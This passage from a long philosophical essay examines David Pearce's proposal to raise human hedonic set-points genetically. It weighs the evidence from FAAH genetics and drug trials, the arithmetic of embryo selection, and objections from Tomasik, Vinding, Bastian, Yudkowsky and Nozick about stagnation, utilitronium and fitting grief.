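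Cameron's case shows that someone can marry, bring up two children and stay active into her late sixties with almost no pain or anxiety. Whether she lives in bliss is less clear, because her zero on a depression questionnaire means only that she reported no symptoms, and many people with ordinary moods could score the same. She also isn't an example of Pearce's design, because her burns went unnoticed instead of causing a protective dip in well-being. Her memory lapses might be ordinary for her age, but mice with reduced FAAH activity also have short-term memory problems, so the lapses may be a side effect of her own low FAAH activity.

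### The drugs that should have copied her

If extra anandamide accounts for Cameron's temperament, drugs that block FAAH should give other people some of it. *The efficacy of elevating anandamide via inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase* (Mayo, Gauffin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of one such drug in 100 people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Half took the drug and half took a placebo for twelve weeks, and everyone received online therapy from the fifth week. Anandamide rose as intended. Symptoms fell by 9.6 points on an 80-point scale in the drug group and by 8.6 in the placebo group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The drug had no measurable effect on anxiety, depression or sleep either.

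Other trials have had similar results. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* (Couttas, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that depressed patients improved by 6.5 points on the drug and 6.1 on placebo, and that a trial for osteoarthritis pain failed. It describes a modest benefit in treating cannabis dependence. That benefit is uncertain, because *What we have learned about the endocannabinoid system in developmental psychopathology* reports that, in the larger of two trials, treatment did not reduce cannabis use compared with placebo. One participant died in an early trial of another FAAH drug. Later investigators attributed the death to that drug's effects on targets other than FAAH.

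These failures don't refute the genetic explanation. Cameron has had her variants since conception, whereas the patients were already ill and took a drug for weeks or months as adults. Mikaeili and colleagues also think that targeting FAAH-OUT may work where blocking the enzyme has not. But the trials make it less likely that one chemical explains her good mood, and they show that a discovery in one remarkable family is still far from a treatment.

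### A dozen genes in a few decades

To support his hope of ending suffering in decades, not centuries, Pearce wrote on HedWeb in 2026 that changing about a dozen genes could "defang and even trivialise" unpleasant experience. He listed SCN9A, FAAH, FAAH-OUT, SLC6A4, BDNF, FKBP5, OPRM1, COMT, CRHR1, HTR2A, OXTR, IL6 and TNF. SCN9A helps nerves send pain signals, and others affect serotonin, stress hormones, the body's own opioids or inflammation.

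Pearce acknowledges the main scientific obstacles. Traits such as mood are polygenic, meaning they are shaped by very many genes with small effects, and most genes influence several traits. A short list of genes with known functions in the nervous system therefore doesn't identify the genes that make some people happier than others. SLC6A4 became famous after early studies linked a variant of it to depression under stress, but much larger studies have failed to confirm the link. SCN9A has a large and well-established effect on physical pain rather than mood, and people born without a working copy injure themselves badly.

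Embryo selection avoids the need to know what each gene does. Parents using IVF could test several embryos and choose the one with the best polygenic index, a score that adds up the small effects of many variants. In the German genetic data, such indices captured 22 to 24% of the differences in height but only 9% of those in education. Suppose that an index for well-being did as well as the one for education, and that parents chose the best of ten embryos. The expected gain, in standard deviations, is

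1.54 × 0.3 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.33

where 1.54 is how far the best of ten random draws lies above the average, 0.3 is the correlation between the index and the trait (the square root of 9%), and dividing by √2 allows for the fact that siblings differ less than strangers do. If the index captured only 1% of the differences, the gain would fall to 0.11.

A gain of a third of a standard deviation is worth having, but it is less than half the gap Diener and colleagues found between people with spinal injuries and the comparison group. If every couple made this selection in every generation and the gains added up, it would take about nine generations, or some 250 years, for the average person to become as happy as the happiest 1 in 740 people today. That rate fits Pearce's old timetable better than his new one.

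Editing could be faster, because it doesn't depend on the right combination turning up among ten embryos. On 5 June 2026, *Nature*'s news service reported the first precise genome editing of human embryos, in an article that HedWeb quotes. The researchers used base editing, which rewrites single letters of DNA. The article described the technique as "far from ready for the clinic", and critics feared a rush to sell it. Pearce looked forward to "a base-edited biosphere". Greater precision removes one obstacle, but nobody knows which letters to change to produce a lifelong good mood. Rewriting a single letter also wouldn't reproduce Cameron's deletion.

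Pearce hopes that AI will work out which genetic edits to make, much as AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold learned from a huge archive of shapes that scientists had already measured. No archive records how people with edited genomes feel over a lifetime, and building one would take time however capable the AI, since a child edited in 2040 would not turn thirty until 2070. Even if AI made the search for promising combinations of edits almost instant, careful parents might still want to see how the first children turned out.

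### What parents would choose

Pearce's argument that people will use such tools begins with a thought experiment in the 2007 talk, in which prospective parents set a dial for their future child's usual mood. He says they might not choose lifelong "superhappiness", but would surely want a happy child, if only because happy children are more fun to raise. He adds that happiness signals success, so ambitious parents would want it too. As most parents turn the dial up, he argues, genes for anxiety and low mood will become rarer, even if nobody accepts his philosophy. He expects prices to fall quickly and the technology to spread as mobile phones did.

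Pearce calls the argument neither rigorous nor decisive. One of his own doubts is that people who no longer age could not keep having children freely on a finite planet, so there may be few generations of free choice left. A more immediate difficulty is that parents can want a happy child without wanting one who can never feel bad. They might choose a cheerful temperament from within today's range and stop there, particularly if going further caused memory lapses or unnoticed burns. Pearce could answer that each generation would judge by its own standards, so children born cheerful might choose an even higher set-point for their own children, though this is a guess about people who do not yet exist.

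Brian Tomasik (2016), in *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative*, doubts that gradients of bliss would last even if parents chose them. Evolution produced both happiness and suffering rather than gradients of bliss, which suggests to him that suffering may give some competitive edge. If so, people who kept the capacity to suffer could gain an economic and evolutionary advantage over those who gave it up. He thinks only a "global singleton", a single power able to stop such competition, could reliably prevent this.

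Evolution's record is weaker evidence against Pearce's design than it looks, because natural selection works by small changes to what already exists and may never have produced that design. Pearce also expects happier people to be better motivated, which would give them a competitive advantage. But he can't dismiss competition altogether, because he argues that wireheads would die out for lack of children. The outcome depends on whether dips in bliss can do everything that pain does. If they fall even slightly short, parents' preferences may not be enough to keep blissful people from being outcompeted.

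### Critics who share the aim

Tomasik and the philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Priorities for reducing suffering*, both put reducing suffering first and credit Pearce with helping to bring them to that view. They would welcome a world without suffering, but they disagree with him about where a small number of dedicated people should put their effort.

Tomasik argues that if Pearce is right that rich parents will pay for happier children out of self-interest, activists have little to add. He also thinks it more likely than not that machine intelligence will replace most biological life on Earth within a few centuries. He would therefore work on shaping the values of whoever or whatever holds power then, and on preventing suffering in machines. Pearce is confident that AI running on ordinary digital computers will never be conscious. Tomasik replies that even a modest chance that this is wrong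 matters, because there could be so many digital minds.

Vinding shares much of Pearce's scepticism about digital minds but still ranks the abolitionist project below other work. He compares reducing suffering to raising taxes. A government that wants to raise the most money concentrates on the rich because they have most of it. Likewise, most expected future suffering may occur in a few terrible futures in which it multiplies out of control. A future in which campaigning brings Pearce's paradise forward by a century is almost by definition not one of those. Vinding says that Pearce agrees that avoiding the worst outcomes is plausibly the main priority, and that Pearce therefore needs to show that his project is a good way to do this.

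Vinding considers the reply that eradicating suffering on Earth might be the best way to make sure that nobody ever carries it into space, as was plausibly true of smallpox. He answers that smallpox was much simpler and, unlike suffering, served no function in its victims. The comparison is stronger than he allows, because someone who cannot suffer is safe from suffering even under a tyrant. But this protects only those who have the new genes, and a tyrant with the same technology could create beings who lack them.

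Both men also think that the main obstacle is people's unwillingness to act, and by 2026 Pearce largely agreed. Vinding reports Pearce's answer that a serious debate about the future of sentience has to wait until people understand what is technically feasible. Vinding offers factory farming as a counterexample, because people already know how to end it and most still pay for it. But he accepts that a hopeful vision can win over people who would be driven away by talk of suffering, since it slowly won him over, and he would keep it as one part of the message.

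One objection to Pearce's project is that people who suffered less might also care less about others' suffering. Tomasik suspects that experience of depression or serious pain may lead people to work against suffering, though he allows that the opposite could be true. Vinding cites studies suggesting that people who have suffered tend to become more empathetic, and says that if anyone edits human traits, compassion looks like a better place to start. In the 2007 talk, Pearce proposes using the same technology to increase empathy, by amplifying mirror neurons (brain cells that respond both to one's own actions and to other people's) and increasing the release of the hormone oxytocin. He offers no evidence that either would extend people's concern to strangers or to animals such as fish.

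Pearce's 2026 postings contain a better answer. Anyone who truly grasped suicidal despair would go insane, he writes, and ending suffering will take "remorseless hyper-systematization" and political cunning as well as kindness. A surgeon can operate well without feeling the patient's pain. But wild animals, unlike patients, cannot ask for help. If parents raise their children's hedonic set-points long before anyone can raise those of other species, people who have never felt pain will have to decide how much to spend on relieving it in animals.

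## Would a life of gradients of bliss be stagnant or inauthentic?

If geneticists could raise hedonic set-points as far as Pearce hopes, and parents wanted them to, the resulting people would feel wonderful, but critics doubt that they would live well. Some say that happiness would fade without pain to compare it with, or that contented people would stop improving their world. Others think that such lives would lack depth, or that bliss would often be the wrong response to events.

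### Does pleasure need pain?

In *The Other Side of Happiness* (2018), the psychologist Brock Bastian argues that pleasure depends on contrast with unpleasant experience. A hot Jacuzzi feels wonderful until the bather adapts to the heat, and then only a jump into a cold pool can restore the pleasure. He also argues that pain and pleasure are linked in the body. In two studies at Ohio State University, researchers gave 167 students either paracetamol or a placebo, and an hour later showed them forty pictures ranging from extremely unpleasant to extremely pleasant. The students on paracetamol reacted less strongly to both the unpleasant and the pleasant pictures. In the study that also asked how much blue the pictures contained, the two groups' answers to that question did not differ. Bastian concludes that killing pain narrows our emotional range.

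The studies show that one drug dulls both feelings, which is a useful warning to anyone designing a happier brain. They don't show that every way of reducing pain would do the same. Jo Cameron, who feels almost no pain, is cheerful. The Jacuzzi example depends only on a difference between two temperatures. On a hedonic range of +70 to +100, a bather could step from a cool pool that felt like +75 into a hot tub that felt like +95 and enjoy the change, even though neither felt bad.

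Bastian therefore needs the stronger claim that people would adapt until the cool pool did feel bad. In *If It Were Possible to Abolish Suffering, Should We Do It?* (2020), Pearce and Bastian debated how far happiness is relative. Pearce argued that lifelong depressives suffer horribly although they have no happiness of their own to compare their suffering with. He also distinguished hedonic tone from income. A 25% pay rise may disappoint someone whose colleagues received 50%, but a similar boost to the brain's reward circuitry would feel good whatever the colleagues felt. Bastian was not persuaded, and suggested in his closing statement that low levels of bliss "might feel quite uncomfortable indeed".

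The depressives show that a feeling can be intense without its opposite, but pleasure and pain may not be symmetrical. Natural selection may have favoured pains that last and pleasures that fade, because an animal that got used to an open wound would stop protecting it, and one that stayed delighted with its last meal would starve. If so, people who are nearly always happy are better evidence for Pearce than people who are always miserable. Most people adapt to a mildly pleasant level, so adaptation evidently does not remove all pleasure. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *Serious Stories* (2009) that he has never heard of people born without physical pain finding weak pleasures intolerable. But nobody has yet lived at +70, and Pearce's engineers would have to make sure that people adapted back to the new set-point rather than to a lower level.

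Bastian also cites the paradox of hedonism, the idea that people who aim directly at happiness tend to miss it. They keep checking how happy they are, and their disappointment makes them less happy. The philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*, answers that the paradox is a problem for people who pursue pleasant activities. If a pill makes someone feel better, taking it works, and the same would be true of a gene.

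### Would contented people stop improving things?

In *A World Without Suffering?* (2009), a series of blog posts, a reader told Pearce that discontent drives progress, so lifelong bliss would end it. Pearce answered that he couldn't exclude this, and that humanity might settle into "some kind of fool's paradise". The danger is greatest in the local maximum he has described elsewhere, where life is so good that nobody looks for anything far better.

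Pearce had already given three replies to the worry about stagnation in HedWeb's *Objections. No 23*, part of the manifesto. First, he argues that even a poor paradise would be much better than the present world. Second, he says that societies that leave their genes alone can get stuck too, and that mind-altering drugs might help people escape, much as programmers add randomness to a search that has settled on a mediocre answer. Third, he expects enhanced dopamine function to make people explore more, and points out that drugs that block dopamine reduce interest in novelty.

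The comparison with the present world is fair, but a critic may prefer a third option, a world with far less suffering and some discontent. The evidence about dopamine is also weak, because even if blocking dopamine dulls curiosity, raising it above normal may not sharpen curiosity. And exploration is only part of progress. A chemist with a great appetite for novelty might drop a hard problem for a more amusing one. To keep at it, she needs her failure to bother her. In the 2007 talk on HedWeb, Pearce calls discontent "arguably the motor of progress" and proposes to keep its functional analogue. For the chemist, this would be a dip in well-being that lasted until she solved the problem. If such dips worked, stagnation would be a risk but not the likely result.

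Stagnation would also do less harm in a blissful society than in ours. Anaesthetics and vaccines matter because they prevent suffering and death. People who had already ended suffering would still have to guard against epidemics and asteroids, but a century without new inventions would hardly be a tragedy for them. Pearce goes further in the manifesto, writing that getting stuck in paradise "is precisely what some of us are after".

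### Utilitronium and the value of variety

Utilitronium, hypothetical matter arranged for maximum pleasure, would be the most extreme form of stagnation, since most people who discuss it assume it would be much the same throughout. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce points out that classical utilitarians' apparent duty to create it would include converting humans and other animals into it. The "shockwave" would consist of self-copying probes that spread the conversion through the galaxy and beyond at close to the speed of light.

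Pearce asks why undifferentiated bliss appeals to almost no one when gradients of bliss attract some people. He suggests that people expect to lose themselves, since undifferentiated bliss "wouldn't be me". But people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they lose their sense of identity during it, and he asks whether anyone would want a far more intense and endless ecstasy to stop. People enjoy losing themselves for a minute partly because they know they will come back, so the comparison is weaker than it looks.

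Pearce still recommends gradients for the foreseeable future, even to classical utilitarians. Minds in uniform bliss could not respond intelligently to the world, and hardly anyone would support creating them. He also suggests a compromise in which utilitronium fills the universe except for an island or archipelago of minds that keep their gradients. He expects that most people would not care if someone converted a rock on the far side of the moon into utilitronium. He proposed the archipelago again on HedWeb in 2026, explaining that some people find "coercive bliss" upsetting.

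Pearce calls wireheading "a recipe for stasis" in his slides, but he does not always regard stasis as a fault. In the 2007 talk, he said his dismissal of uniform bliss might be "too quick", and that there might be states "that simply couldn't be improved upon". In 2026, responding to work by the philosophers William MacAskill and Christian Tarsney, he considered whether a rich diversity of lives would be better than endless utilitronium. As a negative utilitarian, he was "relaxed about either scenario", since neither contains suffering. He added that uniform bliss seems monotonous only from the outside, and that there isn't really an outside perspective.

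Pearce is right that a being in perfect bliss would not be bored. But the people deciding whether to create such beings are not in that state themselves, and they may reasonably care about more than how it would feel.

Pearce seems to value variety only as a means. In HedWeb's *Objections. No 25*, he says that a utilitarian may not mind whether our descendants become wireheads or "emotionally enriched post-Darwinian superminds". He stresses the diversity of possible pleasures in the manifesto because many readers are not utilitarians. Those readers can still support gradients of bliss for their own reasons, but they can expect to disagree with him if machines ever make gradients unnecessary for guidance.

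### Stories and emotional depth

Yudkowsky's essay begins with a writer's worry that a utopia where nothing goes wrong would contain no stories worth reading. On this view, nobody would want to live in a world they would not want to read about, so every good life needs a little pain. He quotes George Orwell's observation that Dickens can make a poor family happy over a roast goose, whereas the inhabitants of perfect worlds have no spontaneous gaiety and are usually somewhat repulsive.

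Yudkowsky then raises doubts of his own. The best story and the best life meet different standards, and people who go years without anyone trying to kill them don't find their lives emptier. A story may need only striving rather than pain. It is also much easier to cause human beings, as they are now, intense pain than equally intense pleasure, so the great stories may be tragedies because happiness "can't shout loud enough" to a reader. If so, the remedy might be stronger pleasures. He thinks Pearce is very probably right that abolishing suffering is feasible.

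Yudkowsky nevertheless leans towards an alternative he calls the "path of courage". People would eliminate the kind of pain that destroys a mind, make themselves more resilient, and keep other kinds of pain. There would be "broken legs, or even broken hearts, but no broken people". He admits that this may appeal to him only because it is a smaller change. A child who grew up in that world might want to abolish broken hearts as well, and he says he doesn't know whether delaying would serve any purpose.

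In 2025, Pearce responded on HedWeb to a similar complaint from viewers of the German television debate. He granted that a blissful world intuitively seems to lack emotional depth, but argued that its wider range of +70 to +100 would give it more depth than ours. He also called happiness "the engine of meaning", because our most intensely pleasurable experiences tend to feel the most meaningful. He answered the view that art requires suffering by pointing out that image generators can make beautiful pictures in seconds.

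The image generators show that a new picture doesn't need a suffering artist, but they learned from pictures people made, so they don't show that art could have developed without suffering artists. The wider range is a good answer if depth means intensity. But people who call grief or love deep often mean that the feeling matches the importance of its object. A thirty-point swing over a football match would be intense but not deep in this sense. A manic person may also find profound significance in something trivial, so feeling that something is meaningful doesn't guarantee that it is.

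### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they would come out briefly to choose the next two years' experiences. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. He thought they want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody has manufactured.

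Recalibration would leave all of this in place. A woman with a higher set-point who felt proud of her novel would really have written it, and if her friends were only pretending to like it, she could find out and feel worse. Her case is closer to Nozick's transformation machine, which turns its users into whatever sort of people they would like to be. He finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about such machines, but the woman would still have to write the novel herself.

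Nozick's objection does apply to utilitronium, because it would neither do anything nor know anything about the world. In *In Defense of Happiness*, Matthew Silverstein (2000) offers a possible defence by accepting that people care about more than their experiences but denying that this shows well-being consists of anything more. Someone can care whether it rains without rain being part of what makes their life go well. Pearce could therefore say that utilitronium has perfect well-being, but people still wouldn't have a decisive reason to choose it, because they may also care about things other than well-being.

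### Is cheerful grief still grief?

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick says that people want contact with the facts and also want their important emotions "to be fitting". Suppose that a man whose hedonic range is +70 to +100 loses his wife. He knows that she is dead, remembers her accurately and misses her company. His hedonic tone falls from +90 to +72, which is still higher than anyone reaches today. His feelings don't seem to fit his loss, even though nobody has deceived him.

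According to Kahane, people have hedonic reasons to feel as good as possible, but they also have "affective reasons" to feel good about what is good and bad about what is bad. A widower, for example, has an affective reason to grieve. Few people think it would be right to take a pleasant holiday if doing so prevented all grief for someone they loved, and Kahane concludes that affective reasons usually take priority. The philosopher Julius Schönherr describes a related distinction. The pain of grief is a reason to want to be without grief, but it is the "wrong kind of reason", because the pain does not show that the loss fails to merit grief.

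Pearce's manifesto doesn't answer this objection. In HedWeb's reply to non-utilitarians, he argues that functional analogues could serve the useful functions of suffering, and that only "the most misanthropic nihilist" would call despair or agony inherently good. But a mourner may think his sorrow is both useless and horrible, and still think it is the right response to his wife's death, so a substitute that served the same functions would not satisfy him.

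Pearce could reply that the widower is responding almost as strongly as he can, because 72 is near the bottom of his range. The dip might keep his thoughts on his wife and make him lose interest in parties. But if it feels as bad as grief does now, the widower is suffering and the project has failed. Pearce therefore has to defend a dip that feels blissful, as his answer to Bastian implies. He has to accept that the widower would not feel bad about something bad, and that grief as we know it would disappear.

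Many people would be reluctant to give up the pain of grief. Big Think quotes a thought experiment by the critic Louis Menand about a pill that removes the physical pain of bereavement, including sleeplessness and weeping, without weakening love for the dead or memory of them. Menand assumes that grief passes after six months, so the pill would let the mourner feel today as he will feel then. The philosopher Sean Greenberg (2010) would take it without hesitation, but most of the people he asked were disinclined to, and some said that the pain of grief is essential to being human.

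Some people already respond to a death almost as if they had taken the pill. Dan Moller's *Love and Death* (2007) cites research finding that many people show little distress after a close relation dies and continue to function well, with no sign of denial or illness. Moller worries that people who recover quickly can no longer appreciate what they have lost. In *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, Aaron Smuts says the real problem is that they no longer care for the person who died. *Grief and Recovery* (Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder, 2017) argues that someone who recovers within two or three months and remarries does not thereby wrong the dead or diminish the earlier relationship. Pearce's widower might go on caring for years, which would meet Smuts's objection. But he would never have felt bad, so a defence of quick recovery doesn't fully apply to him.

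Kahane himself doesn't think that affective reasons rule out mood enhancement, partly because our emotional lives are "already awry". People often feel worse than their situation warrants, and nobody could respond emotionally to all the evil in the world. He also suggests that relief may take priority once mental suffering passes a certain level.

The case for fitting grief is also a serious objection only to Pearce's last step, from a world with little suffering to a world with none. Kahane accepts that hedonic reasons settle the matter for physical pain, so nobody needs to feel agony to respond properly to cancer. *The Rationality of Emotions Across Time* discusses fittingness only for emotions that are about something, and sets aside moods such as depression. A hyperthymic person can still mourn despite having a high hedonic set-point. So we could end agony and depression, and make people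 much happier, without abolishing grief.

### Keeping or rewriting preferences

To reassure those who fear becoming someone else, Pearce promises that people could keep their preference architecture, such as ranking Mozart above Beethoven. In the 2009 posts, he calls raising the set-point "a radically conservative strategy", but concedes that to stress this conservatism "is arguably to underplay" the change. The world of depressed people is unimaginably different from that of happy people, and he expects the world of the superhappy to differ at least as much from ours. In the essay on utilitronium, he leaves open whether gradients of bliss would preserve the self.

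The radical rewriting of preferences that Pearce favours in the 2007 talk would change people even more. As an example of what evolution can make people enjoy, he quotes Genghis Khan on the happiness of scattering one's enemies and seeing their cities in ashes. Losing that preference is hard to object to, but Pearce also has milder ones in mind. He says the rewriting is optional, however.

The reassurance therefore has some value as a statement of what might be technically possible. A person's ranking of composers, and most of their friendships and ambitions, could survive a large rise in hedonic tone. But it cannot cover every preference. In the debate with Bastian, Pearce makes one exception, for people who value the involuntary suffering of others. The widower who would rather grieve for his wife than feel blissful is another exception, although he wants to keep only his own suffering.

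The promise offers the least protection under Pearce's preferred method, editing the genes of embryos. An adult who takes a mood-raising drug already has preferences to preserve and can stop if the drug changes them too much, but an embryo has no preferences yet. If parents and doctors edit its genes for temperament, they will influence what the child comes to want as well as how happy it feels, without its consent. Parents already shape their children's tastes through upbringing, but a child can reject its upbringing more easily than it can change its genes.
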